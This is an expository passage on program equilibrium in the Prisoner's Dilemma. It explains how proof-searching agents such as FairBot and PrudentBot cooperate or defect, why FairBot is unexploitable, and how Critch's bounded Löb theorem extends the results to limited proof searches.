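| 2 and above | True | False | D |

PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3 points. Now suppose the opponent is FairBot. In the earlier table, FairBot plays D against DefectBot from level 1 upwards. The sentence inside the box is then true at every level, so the second condition always holds. The rest of PrudentBot's definition is the same as FairBot's, and the two cooperate at every level.

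The tables also explain why PrudentBot has to refer to a third program. If a modal agent of rank 0 provably cooperates with FairBot, it plays C at every level, so FairBot also plays C against it at every level, as CooperateBot does. The move of a rank 0 agent depends on nothing else about its opponent, so the agent must cooperate with CooperateBot as well. Barasz and colleagues call this result surprising, because references to other programs had seemed a clumsy part of the definition that a careful design might avoid.

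The outcome of a match between modal agents has been proved to depend only on the agents' formulas. ExactCopy is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when Peano arithmetic proves that they always make the same moves.

A formula may also mention the agent's own move, but only inside a box. This adds nothing new, because the existence theorem lets us rewrite the formula without that mention. For example, Payor's two-player program satisfies A ↔ □(□A → B), where A is the program's own cooperation and B is the opponent's. When two copies meet, all the boxes are true at level 0, so both play C there. The conditional □A → B is then true at level 0, so both play C at level 1, and the same reasoning applies at every level above.

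### Software that solves the matches

A computer can fill in these tables without searching for proofs. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program for the 2013 project that finds the outcome for any two reasonably simple modal agents. The program helped them and their colleagues find PrudentBot, and they later used it to check their paper's results. Before they had the program, their best candidate was Masquerade, which did not cooperate with the original FairBot. Workshop participants started calling the matches "modal combat", which gave Arbital's article its title. Sevilla later wrote a version in the Wolfram language and describes it as working but "hugely inefficient".

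Such a program is only as reliable as its code and the theorems behind it. A proof assistant offers a stricter check, because its users write definitions and proofs in a formal language and a small core program, the kernel, verifies every step. In 2026, A. M. Berns published *Formalized agent foundations*, a library for the proof assistant Lean 4 that includes the modal agents of the 2014 paper. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library treats provability as unlimited, so it does not measure proof length, and it has no component that runs the programs.

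The method doesn't extend to every program that acts on proofs. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates if some formal system proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent is unexploitable. Whether an opponent is unexploitable depends on how it plays against *every* program, and provability logic has no quantifier to express that. They list finding a practical way to analyse such programs as an open problem.

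## Why defectors cannot exploit FairBot

FairBot's proof search lets it cooperate with other FairBots and also makes it unexploitable, meaning that no program can get 3 points while FairBot gets 0. We can show this without checking each program separately.

### The proof

Suppose FairBot plays C against some opponent X. Only one line of FairBot's code returns C, and FairBot reaches it only if PA proves "X plays C against FairBot". If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so X does play C. FairBot therefore never plays C against an opponent that plays D.

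The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem and assumes nothing about X's code. Critch and colleagues prove the result for FairBot_k with any limit k on the proof search, because a FairBot whose search is too short to find a proof plays D. Two FairBots, however, need a large enough limit to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues show that CIMCIC is unexploitable for a similar reason. It plays C only if it has proved "if CIMCIC plays C, then the opponent plays C". Because this conditional is true, the opponent also plays C whenever CIMCIC does.

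The proof that FairBot finds has to be about the match it is playing. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with a program called JustBot:

```
JustBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

JustBot makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, but it bases that move on how the opponent plays against FairBot, not against JustBot. Consider an opponent that plays C if the other program's text is identical to FairBot's, and D otherwise. PA proves that this opponent plays C against FairBot, so JustBot plays C. JustBot's text is different from FairBot's, so the opponent plays D against JustBot and gets 3 points. Only an opponent that compares texts can do this. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents respond in the same way to any two programs that PA proves always make the same moves.

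### When consistency is enough

The proof assumes that PA is sound, but consistency is enough against many opponents. Suppose X is a program that halts and returns D against FairBot. Its run is a finite calculation, so PA can prove that X plays D. PA also proves that no program returns two different moves, so if it proved that X plays C as well, it would prove a contradiction. If PA is consistent, FairBot therefore finds no proof that X plays C, so it plays D.

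This argument doesn't work if X never returns a move, or if X is an arithmetical formula. A formula plays D if it is false, and PA can't refute every false sentence. A consistent theory might therefore prove that such an opponent plays C even though it actually plays D.

| Opponent that plays D | What FairBot's theory must satisfy |
|---|---|
| A program that returns D | It proves no contradiction |
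| A program that never returns a move, if the rules count this as D | It never proves that a program returns C when it doesn't |
| A false arithmetical formula | It proves no false sentence of this kind |

Soundness covers all three rows.

### A FairBot with an unsound theory

Let T be the consistent but unsound theory that adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. Let FairBot_T be a FairBot that looks for proofs in T instead of PA, and let it play against this opponent:

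```
InconsistencyBot(X):
    if PA proves "0 = 1":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

InconsistencyBot ignores its input and plays C only if PA is inconsistent.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T proves "PA proves 0 = 1" | This is T's extra axiom |
| 2 | T proves "InconsistencyBot plays C against FairBot_T" | Step 1 and InconsistencyBot's code |
| 3 | FairBot_T plays C | It finds the proof from step 2 |
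| 4 | PA doesn't prove 0 = 1 | PA is consistent |
| 5 | InconsistencyBot plays D | Step 4 and InconsistencyBot's code |

InconsistencyBot gets 3 points and FairBot_T gets 0. The ordinary FairBot plays D against InconsistencyBot, because PA, if sound, doesn't prove its own inconsistency.

The proof in step 2 is short, so a FairBot_T with a modest search limit also finds it. InconsistencyBot can also be a real program that searches PA proofs and returns C if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, this program runs forever, but it would still get 3 points in a tournament that counts a missing answer as D.

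FairBot_T's flaw doesn't show in matches against the usual opponents. It defects against DefectBot because T is consistent. Barasz and colleagues point out that it even cooperates with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, although PA+1's axiom that PA is consistent contradicts T.

An opponent can exploit FairBot_T without referring to inconsistency. T proves that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T proves that PA proves every sentence. T therefore proves that any opponent that plays C if PA proves a particular sentence will play C. One such opponent, whose requirement may look reasonable, plays C if PA proves that FairBot_T defects against DefectBot, and D otherwise. PA can't prove this, since doing so would amount to proving that T, and therefore PA, is consistent. So the opponent plays D, while FairBot_T plays C.

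### What PA can prove about FairBot's safety

The same difficulty arises with the ordinary FairBot, which plays D against DefectBot although PA doesn't prove this. FairBot plays D only if PA has no proof of "DefectBot plays C against FairBot". PA refutes this sentence, so it proves the sentence if and only if it is inconsistent. To prove that FairBot plays D, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't do if it is consistent. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that FairBot plays C against DefectBot either, so FairBot's move is undecidable in PA.

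PA+1 does prove that FairBot plays D:

1. PA proves that DefectBot plays D against FairBot.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot plays C, it would be inconsistent.
3. PA is consistent, by the extra axiom of PA+1.
4. So PA doesn't prove that DefectBot plays C, and FairBot plays D.

PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 by itself. It lacks only step 3.

Löb's theorem shows how little PA can prove about FairBot's safety in general. Let p be the sentence "X plays C against FairBot". X fails to exploit FairBot if

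FairBot plays C → p.

FairBot is safe against X if X cooperates whenever FairBot does. FairBot plays C exactly when PA proves p, the statement that X cooperates with FairBot, so the claim that FairBot is safe against X is the same as □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p → p only if it proves p. PA can therefore prove that FairBot is safe against X only if it can prove that X cooperates.

PA+1 can carry out the consistency argument for all programs at once and prove that no program that returns D ever gets C from FairBot. It can't carry out the general argument from soundness, because that argument needs a formula for arithmetical truth, and no such formula exists.

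PA+1 has a similar gap. Gödel's theorem, as Norrish states it in *V. Gödel II*, applies to all sufficiently strong theories, so PA+1 can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PA+1 therefore doesn't prove that a FairBot searching for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot. That proof requires PA+2, which adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

FairBot doesn't need any of these proofs to be safe. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates and plays D if it finds none, whether or not PA can prove that the search will fail. The missing proofs matter to other programs that try to verify how FairBot treats defectors.

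### Two FairBots are a program equilibrium

Since FairBot is unexploitable, only three outcomes are possible when it plays. The table gives FairBot's points first.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot plays C | 2, 2 | Impossible |
| FairBot plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

FairBot's opponent can get 2, 1 or 0 points, but never 3. Two FairBots with a large enough search limit get 2 points each. If either player submits a different program, that player can't get more than 2, because the other program is still a FairBot. Two such FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

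The table also shows that FairBot always gets at least 1 point. DefectBot has the same guarantee, but it never gets the 2 points for mutual cooperation.

Neither player gains by replacing FairBot, but some replacements leave the player's payoff unchanged. A player who switches to CooperateBot, for example, still gets 2 points against the remaining FairBot. Critch defines program equilibrium more strictly than Tennenholtz, as a pair of programs in which any replacement would lower the payoff of the player who makes it. Taken literally, this definition excludes two FairBots, although Critch counts such pairs as equilibria. Two copies of ExactCopy meet the strict definition.

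If one player submits FairBot and the other CooperateBot, they also get 2 points each, but this is not an equilibrium because the player with FairBot could switch to DefectBot and get 3.

Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if neither player can gain by changing only their own move in the original game, then two programs that always play those moves are a program equilibrium. This is because a program that ignores its input makes the same move whatever the other player submits.

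However, leaving mutual defection is easier in the game between programs. If two players use DefectBot and one switches to FairBot, both still get 1 point. The other player can then also switch to FairBot, which raises both payoffs to 2. In the original game, the first player to switch from D to C would get 0.

### The objection from causal decision theory

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Critch describes a match in which this theory seems to recommend defection. Two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. The first FairBot finds a proof that the second will play C, and decides to play C before the second has printed anything. What the second prints then has no effect on what the first prints, so it seems the second should print D to get 3 points instead of 2.

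Critch replies that no opponent can play D while FairBot plays C. When two FairBots play each other, the second has no causal effect on the first when it prints its move, but it can't treat the two moves as independent.

Suppose the second player tries to exploit the first FairBot by adding a final line to its copy of FairBot that changes C to D just before printing. The first FairBot reads this line along with the rest of the code. PA proves that the altered program always prints D, so the first FairBot plays D too, and the second player gets 1 point instead of 2.

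No program can play D against FairBot and receive C in return. Part of Critch's reply makes a weaker point, that the second FairBot cannot print D because its code determines that it prints C. This alone doesn't show that C is the better choice, because every move a deterministic program doesn't make is impossible in this sense, including moves that would have been better.

Critch compares the case to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box. The choice can't change what is in the boxes, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But people who take only the closed box usually leave with more money.

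When two FairBots play, the causal link comes before the decision. The first program reads the second's code, which determines both the second program's move and what the first can prove about it. Someone who follows causal decision theory could still submit FairBot, because the choice of program affects the opponent's move. The disagreement is about how a program should evaluate its output once the opponent has read its code. Critch thinks this requires a new account of what it means for such a program to decide well.

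His reply also depends on each program running exactly as written. If someone tampered with the second computer after the programs had exchanged their code, it could print D while the first FairBot still played C. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of the set-up.

### Cooperators that FairBot fails to recognise

FairBot plays D whenever it finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, even if the opponent does cooperate. Suppose we swap the moves in InconsistencyBot, so that the new program plays C if PA is consistent. It does play C, but PA can't prove this, so FairBot plays D and gets 3 points while the cooperator gets 0. FairBot also gets 3 points against CupodBot.

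In other cases both sides lose, as when FairBot meets CautiousFairBot, which also requires PA to be consistent. Both play C against CooperateBot, but they play D against each other and get 1 point each.

FairBot is never exploited, so it never gets 0 points. Critch and colleagues prove that CupodBot, by contrast, never exploits its opponent and so never gets 3 points, because it plays D only after finding a proof that its opponent plays D.

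No program that always halts can guarantee both that it is never exploited and that it never exploits its opponent. For any such program X, we can write an opponent that runs X on the opponent's own code and then makes the opposite move. One of the two plays C and the other plays D, so one exploits the other. If X is FairBot, the opponent is the one that plays C and gets 0, because FairBot can't be exploited.

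### Whether to cooperate with CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would score one point more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues reject the view that this is "a feature, not a bug", which credits FairBot for offering cooperation even to programs that trust it blindly. They think this view comes from picturing the programs as people. Many situations have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, and in many of them nobody would hesitate to defect.

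Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The person would prefer to stay at home and avoid infecting anyone. The cold virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make the person sick enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. These payoffs put the person in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. To cooperate in return, the person would have to go out and infect others, which nobody would consider doing for the virus's sake.

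Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious but think it makes a serious point. Agents aren't labeled as such in the world, and things as different as viruses and governments show signs of goal-directed behavior. If we consider enough hypothetical situations, we can describe almost any of these things as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore's 1987 paper on games between Turing machines similarly held that rational behavior should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

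Barasz and colleagues say that one might negotiate with the virus if it could predict what its host will do and mutate accordingly. The payoffs would also no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma if the person cared about the virus as much as about healthy friends.

This last point answers much of the moral objection. Someone who feels it is wrong to take advantage of a trusting opponent probably cares about what happens to that opponent, and the payoffs should already include that concern. If a player prefers (C,C) to a one-sided gain, then 3 points is the wrong value for the one-sided gain. If the payoffs are correct, playing D against CooperateBot is worth 1 point more than playing C.

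Incentives give reasons both for and against exploiting CooperateBot. Against FairBot, CooperateBot gets 2 points, just as another FairBot does, so players who expect to face only FairBots have no reason to protect themselves from defectors. If many of them submit CooperateBot, a player can gain by submitting DefectBot. A program that plays D against CooperateBot gives players a reason to cooperate only conditionally. But other programs can very easily verify that an unconditional cooperator cooperates, and a program that exploits it gives players a reason to choose something more complicated. A program that tries to tell unconditional from conditional cooperators may also defect against a conditional one by mistake.

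### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is the remedy that Barasz and colleagues propose:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

We call PrudentBot's two conditions the match test and the DefectBot test. The match test is the same as FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The DefectBot test checks whether the opponent defects against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

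FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that this proof exists, so the only remaining test is whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots.

For two PrudentBots, we first show that PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot test. PA proves that DefectBot plays D against PrudentBot. PA+1 therefore proves that PA has no proof of the opposite, so DefectBot fails the match test and PrudentBot plays D against it. Each PrudentBot therefore passes the other's DefectBot test, and the two cooperate as well.

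A pair of PrudentBots is also a program equilibrium, since they get 2 points each and no opponent can get more than 2 from an unexploitable program. But a player who switches to CooperateBot now gets 0 instead of 2.

### Why the DefectBot test uses a stronger theory

If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, two copies would defect against each other. A copy would pass the DefectBot test only if PA proved that the copy plays D against DefectBot. The copy plays D there because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency. Each copy would therefore fail the other's test. This version of PrudentBot would also defect against FairBot for the same reason.

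We could try to avoid PA+1 by having each program search for proofs of both "the opponent plays C" and "the opponent plays D", and copy whichever move it proves first. Against DefectBot, the program would soon find a short proof that DefectBot plays D. PA could then prove that the program plays D by checking the finitely many texts that come earlier in the search, without proving its own consistency. But when two such programs meet, there can be self-fulfilling proofs of both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the outcome may depend on which proof comes first in the search.

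Using a stronger theory for the DefectBot test doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot still needs a proof that its opponent plays C. If an opponent passes the DefectBot test when it should have failed, PrudentBot gets 2 points instead of 3, but never 0. Barasz and colleagues add that a theory much stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

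A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 is one of these opponents. It plays D against DefectBot, but proving this takes PA+2, so it fails PrudentBot's DefectBot test and PrudentBot plays D. Assuming PA+1 is sound, it doesn't prove that PrudentBot plays C, so this FairBot also plays D. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for the DefectBot test, the two would cooperate.

| Opponent | FairBot's points | PrudentBot's points | PrudentBot's points with PA+2 in the DefectBot test |
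|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot that searches in PA+1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ordinary PrudentBot gains a point against CooperateBot and loses one against the FairBot that searches in PA+1, so which program does better depends on the likely opponents. Barasz and colleagues expect these to be mostly programs that ignore their opponents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs that respond to predictions of the opponent's behavior, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" for such a population.

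These results assume that players have an unlimited proof search. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a limited search can solve the problem only by searching longer proofs, not by moving to a stronger theory, because proving that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails may take more than k symbols.

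## FairBots with a limited proof search

An unlimited FairBot can't run on a real computer, because its search never ends if there is no proof to find. According to MIRI, some readers objected to such idealised players and worried that not all of the results would hold for finite computations. FairBot_k is a version that always finishes:

```
FairBot_k(X):
    for every text of at most k symbols:
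        if the text is a proof of "X(FairBot_k) = C":
            return C
    return D
```

The limit k is a number in the source code. Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so FairBot_k always returns a move.

The limit can change the outcome even in simple matches. Critch and colleagues consider a CupodBot with a 10-character limit playing against DefectBot. Any proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters, so CupodBot finds no proof and plays C. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and plays D. Similarly, FairBot_10 plays D against CooperateBot, while a FairBot with a large enough limit plays C.

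### Why a larger limit might not help

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate only if the sentence "FairBot_k plays C against FairBot_k" has a proof of at most k symbols. But this sentence is about proofs of at most k symbols. If a programmer raises k to allow a longer proof, the sentence changes, and its proof may also get longer. If the required length grew as fast as k, no limit would be large enough.

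The notation alone could cause this. In PA, the number k is usually written as 0 with k copies of the symbol S in front of it, which takes more than k symbols. No proof that mentions FairBot_k in this notation could fit within FairBot_k's limit. Binary notation avoids this because it needs only about lg k digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. A trillion, for example, has 40 binary digits. From here on, PA means PA with an efficient notation like this.

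In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people told him they expected limited FairBots to cooperate too. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "a little suspicious", since the reason a claim hasn't been written up is sometimes that it is false. He then gave a proof in a preprint (Critch, 2016) and published it in a journal, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

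### Why the theorem needs a parameter

The obvious way to adapt Löb's theorem is to replace □ with □_k. The theorem would then state that if PA proves □_k φ → φ for some particular k, then PA proves φ.

This is false. Suppose PA is consistent, and let φ be a contradiction, ⊥. Then no text of at most k symbols is a proof of ⊥, and PA can prove this by a finite check of all such texts. PA therefore proves □_k ⊥ → ⊥, but not ⊥.

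The premise is too easy to satisfy, because an exhaustive check much longer than k symbols is enough to prove it. Critch therefore requires one proof that covers every k at once. No exhaustive check can provide this, since there are infinitely many values of k. He calls the result the parametric bounded Löb theorem. Let p[k] be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that gives a proof limit for each k. If PA proves

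for all k, □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k],

and f grows fast enough, then there is a threshold k₂ such that PA proves

for all k > k₂, p[k].

If p[k] is ⊥ for every k, the premise is that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction. The theorem then reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### What the proof costs

How fast f has to grow depends on how many symbols three operations take. In the table, c stands for a constant that may differ between entries.

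| Operation | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Writing the number k | c · lg k |
| Joining a proof of φ → χ that has a symbols to a proof of φ that has b symbols | a + b + c |
| Proving inside PA that a sentence has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, if it has one | E(ℓ) |

The first addition to proof length comes from applying a general result to a particular k. If PA has an N-symbol proof that a statement holds for all k, then the statement for k = 1,000,000 has a proof of N symbols plus the few needed to write in the number. The total length grows only with lg k.

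The last of these usually adds the most to the proof's length. Inner necessitation, □φ → □□φ, holds because PA can check any proof by calculation. Writing out this calculation as a PA proof takes more symbols than the proof it checks, and the function E describes how much longer it is.

Critch's condition requires f(k) to grow faster than E(O(lg k)), where O(lg k) stands for any fixed multiple of lg k. This condition comes from the proof, which has the same structure as the proof for unlimited search but uses an additional limit, g(k), for proofs of the self-referential sentence ψ[k].

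| Line | Without a limit | With a limit | What the limit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | ψ[k] ↔ (□_g ψ[k] → p[k]) | One proof covers all k |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | □_g ψ[k] → □_{g + c lg k}(□_g ψ[k] → p[k]) | Writing k into line 1 and joining the result to the proof of ψ[k] |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | □_g ψ[k] → □_{E(g)} □_g ψ[k] | Checking the proof of ψ[k] inside PA |
| 4 | □ψ → □φ | □_g ψ[k] → □_{g + E(g) + c lg k} p[k] | Joining the proofs from lines 2 and 3 |
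| 5 | □φ → φ | □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] | This is the premise |
| 6 | □ψ → φ | □_g ψ[k] → p[k] | **Requires g + E(g) + c lg k ≤ f(k)** |
| 7 | ψ | ψ[k] | Nothing, by line 1 |
| 8 | □ψ | □_g ψ[k] | **Requires N + c lg k ≤ g, where N is the length of the proof of line 7** |
| 9 | φ | p[k] | Nothing, by lines 6 and 8 |

Lines 6 to 9 hold only when k is large enough to meet the two requirements. Line 6 requires g to be small enough that the proof of p[k] fits within f(k), while line 8 requires it to be large enough that the proof of ψ[k] fits within g. Some g meets both requirements if f grows fast enough. For example, if f(k) = k and E is a polynomial, g can be the square of lg k. This g eventually exceeds N + c lg k, and E(g) is at most about a fixed power of lg k, which k eventually exceeds.

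Line 8 shows that the required proof grows more slowly than the limit. PA proves line 7 for all large k with a single proof, so N doesn't depend on k. Doubling k adds one binary digit to its length, so the proof for that particular k needs only a few more symbols.

### Two copies of FairBot_k

To apply the theorem to FairBot_k, let p[k] be the sentence "FairBot_k plays C against FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. The premise is that if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, then p[k] is true. As with the unlimited FairBot, this follows from the code. Only the number k in the code changes, so PA can prove the premise for all k at once.

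By the theorem, PA proves that p[k] holds for all k above some threshold. This general proof has a fixed length M, so the proof for a particular k has about M + c lg k symbols. Once k is larger than this length, FairBot_k finds the proof and cooperates.

When the two programs have different texts, the proof limit must leave a little extra room for the lines that turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof that one of them does. Critch and colleagues solve the same problem for FairBot_k against CIMCIC by setting f(k) to k/2, rounded down. A proof that both programs cooperate then uses at most half of the limit, which leaves more than enough room for the additional lines.

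Critch's second theorem covers programs with different limits on proof length. The length of the opponent's source code matters here because a proof about the opponent has to mention that code. For example, if n is a number with 2,000 irregular digits, no proof of at most 1,000 symbols can state that FairBot_n cooperates, so FairBot_1000 plays D against it. A long comment in the opponent's code can cause the same problem.

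The theorem therefore lets each program's limit grow with the length of its opponent's code. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, where the function G determines how the maximum proof length depends on the opponent's length. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if both their limits exceed some threshold.

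### The conditions in the later papers

Critch and colleagues applied the journal version of the theorem in 2022. They assume that E(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ, so E(O(lg k)) is another multiple of lg k and f only has to grow faster than lg k. This matches the preprint's condition, except that f only has to exceed *some* positive multiple of lg k, whereas the preprint requires it to overtake every constant multiple.

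The weaker version is not enough. Let f(k) be half of lg k, rounded down, and let p[k] be the false sentence "k ≠ k". Any proof of this sentence must contain the numeral for k, which is at least lg k symbols long, so no proof fits within f(k). PA can prove this for all k, so the premise holds. But the conclusion, that k ≠ k for all large k, is false. The mistake doesn't affect FairBot_k, because its limit f(k) = k eventually exceeds every multiple of lg k.

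Line 6 of the proof is a line in a PA proof, so PA must also be able to prove that f(k) is larger than g + E(g) + c lg k. Levine calls this requirement internal domination. A computable function can grow fast enough without PA being able to prove that it does. For f(k) = k and a polynomial E, the proof is elementary.

Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem only for f(k) = k. Their version concludes that p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above a threshold, which is exactly what FairBot_k needs. They don't simply assume that their proof system is efficient.

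| What Critch and colleagues assume about the proof system | Status in Duclaux and colleagues' system |
|---|---|
| It can express every computable function | True, because the system contains PA |
| It can write k in about lg k symbols | True, because the system uses binary numerals |
| Proofs can introduce abbreviations | Not needed |
| E(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ | Replaced by a proof that E(ℓ) is at most a polynomial of degree 16 |

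The last row is the most important. A polynomial of degree 16 grows much faster than a linear function, but the theorem's proof applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of lg k, so the result is still far below k for large k.

### How large k has to be

None of these papers gives a numerical threshold. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their thresholds exist but don't calculate them. Critch and colleagues ask readers what two CupodBots do when k is 10¹², but the theorem behind the answer only covers "k large", and they don't show that 10¹² is large enough.

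If we ignore all constants in the polynomial bound and only require k to exceed (lg k)¹⁶, k has to be about 10³³. The true threshold could be much lower, because degree 16 is only an upper bound on the cost of checking a proof. It could also be higher, because this estimate leaves out the fixed length of the general proof.

Levine lists the problem as open. He asks how long the shortest proof of Löb's conclusion can be, given a proof of the premise with a certain number of symbols. An explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, he suggests programming a limited proof search in a weak theory and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate. But p[k] is a different sentence for each k, so cooperation between two copies of FairBot_1000 doesn't by itself imply cooperation between two copies of FairBot_1001.

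The search is also extremely slow because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 symbols, so no computer could finish even FairBot_100's search. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the program checks the texts. If both programs begin with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second.

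This shortcut works only when a proof exists. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k still has to search every text before playing D. A practical program could stop earlier and defect. It would remain unexploitable but might miss some proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a smarter search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they list building them as an open problem.

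### Proving that a search fails

Löb's theorem shows that certain proof searches succeed. But some programs cooperate only because a search fails, and it is much harder for an opponent to prove that failure within a limited proof search.

If FairBot_k finds no proof, PA can confirm the failure by checking every text of at most k symbols. But a proof that does this has far more than k symbols. We call a proof that a search failed a *certificate*. If every failed search of k symbols had a certificate of at most k symbols, an opponent with the same limit could always find it. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is impossible, using a program called AntiBot:

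```
AntiBot_k(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose AntiBot_k plays against a copy of itself and finds the proof. It then plays C, so the system has proved a false sentence, which a sound system can't do. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot_k plays D. The sentence it was trying to prove is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

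AntiBot plays D only because its search fails, so any proof that it plays D also proves that the search fails. Every such proof must have more than k symbols.

AntiBot resembles the program that defects when it can prove its opponent cooperates. Each does the opposite of what it proves its own copy will do. But limiting the search makes the self-defeating sentence provable, although only by a proof too long for the program to find.

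### The bounded consistency problem

AntiBot is an artificial case, but the same difficulty arises in ordinary matches. It comes from statements of the form

Con(n): no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n by an exhaustive check. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in a 1986 paper, showed that there is a positive number ε such that every PA proof of Con(n) has at least nᵋ symbols. If ε were 1/2, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would have at least 1,000 symbols.

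A limited version of Gödel's argument gives a bound of this kind. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G has no proof with g or fewer symbols".

1. If G had such a proof, PA could check it in E(g) symbols. Together, the proof and the check would lead to a contradiction in about g + E(g) symbols.
2. Suppose n is at least this large. Con(n) then implies that G has no proof of at most g symbols, which is what G states. Any proof of Con(n) therefore becomes a proof of G after we add a comparatively short argument.
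3. G has no proof of at most g symbols, because such a proof would make G false. So the proof of Con(n) must have nearly g symbols or more.

If E is a polynomial of degree 16, we can take g to be roughly the sixteenth root of n. A more efficient way of checking proofs gives a larger ε.

The lower limit rules out very short proofs of Con(n) but leaves open whether a proof of about n symbols exists. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem and know of no one who has settled it.

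### Matches that depend on it

Their simplest example is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot:

```
CupodTrollBot_k(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "X has the same text as CupodBot_k":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Against FairBot_k, the sentence that CupodTrollBot tries to prove is false, so its search fails and it plays C. FairBot_k should therefore cooperate too, but first it has to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

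It is easy to prove that the two texts differ, but this doesn't show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, because an inconsistent system would also prove that they are the same. If the system had a contradiction short enough to leave room for a few more lines, CupodTrollBot would find a proof of that false sentence and play D. So a proof that its search fails also shows that there is no such contradiction. If FairBot_k finds this proof, the system can prove Con(n), for an n only slightly below k, in only slightly more than k symbols. The bounded consistency problem is whether the system can do this.

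A constant factor matters here. If the shortest certificate had 2k symbols, a FairBot with a limit of k would never find it.

The same problem affects PrudentBot, because FairBot_k passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test only if PrudentBot can prove that FairBot_k's search fails against DefectBot. The table shows the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues derive for large k when all programs have the same limit. The first move in each pair belongs to the first program in the row.

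| Match | If the certificate is too long | If the certificate fits |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | D, D | C, C |
| Two PrudentBots | D, D | C, C |
| CupodBot and CIMCIC | C, D | C, C or D, D |

In the last match, CIMCIC and CupodBot both cooperate if CIMCIC can prove within the limit that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's. If it can't, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds its proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. In 2022, Critch and colleagues could rule out only the outcome in which CupodBot defects and CIMCIC cooperates.

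The difficulty arises because all the programs search in one system with the same limit. If CupodTrollBot's limit stays fixed and FairBot's limit is much larger, FairBot can find the exhaustive check and cooperate. A stronger theory would also help, if the rules allowed one. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves Con(n) for all n with one proof of fixed length, and applying this to a particular n adds only about lg n symbols. A limited PrudentBot could therefore still pass FairBot_k if it used PA+1 for its DefectBot test, as the unlimited PrudentBot does.

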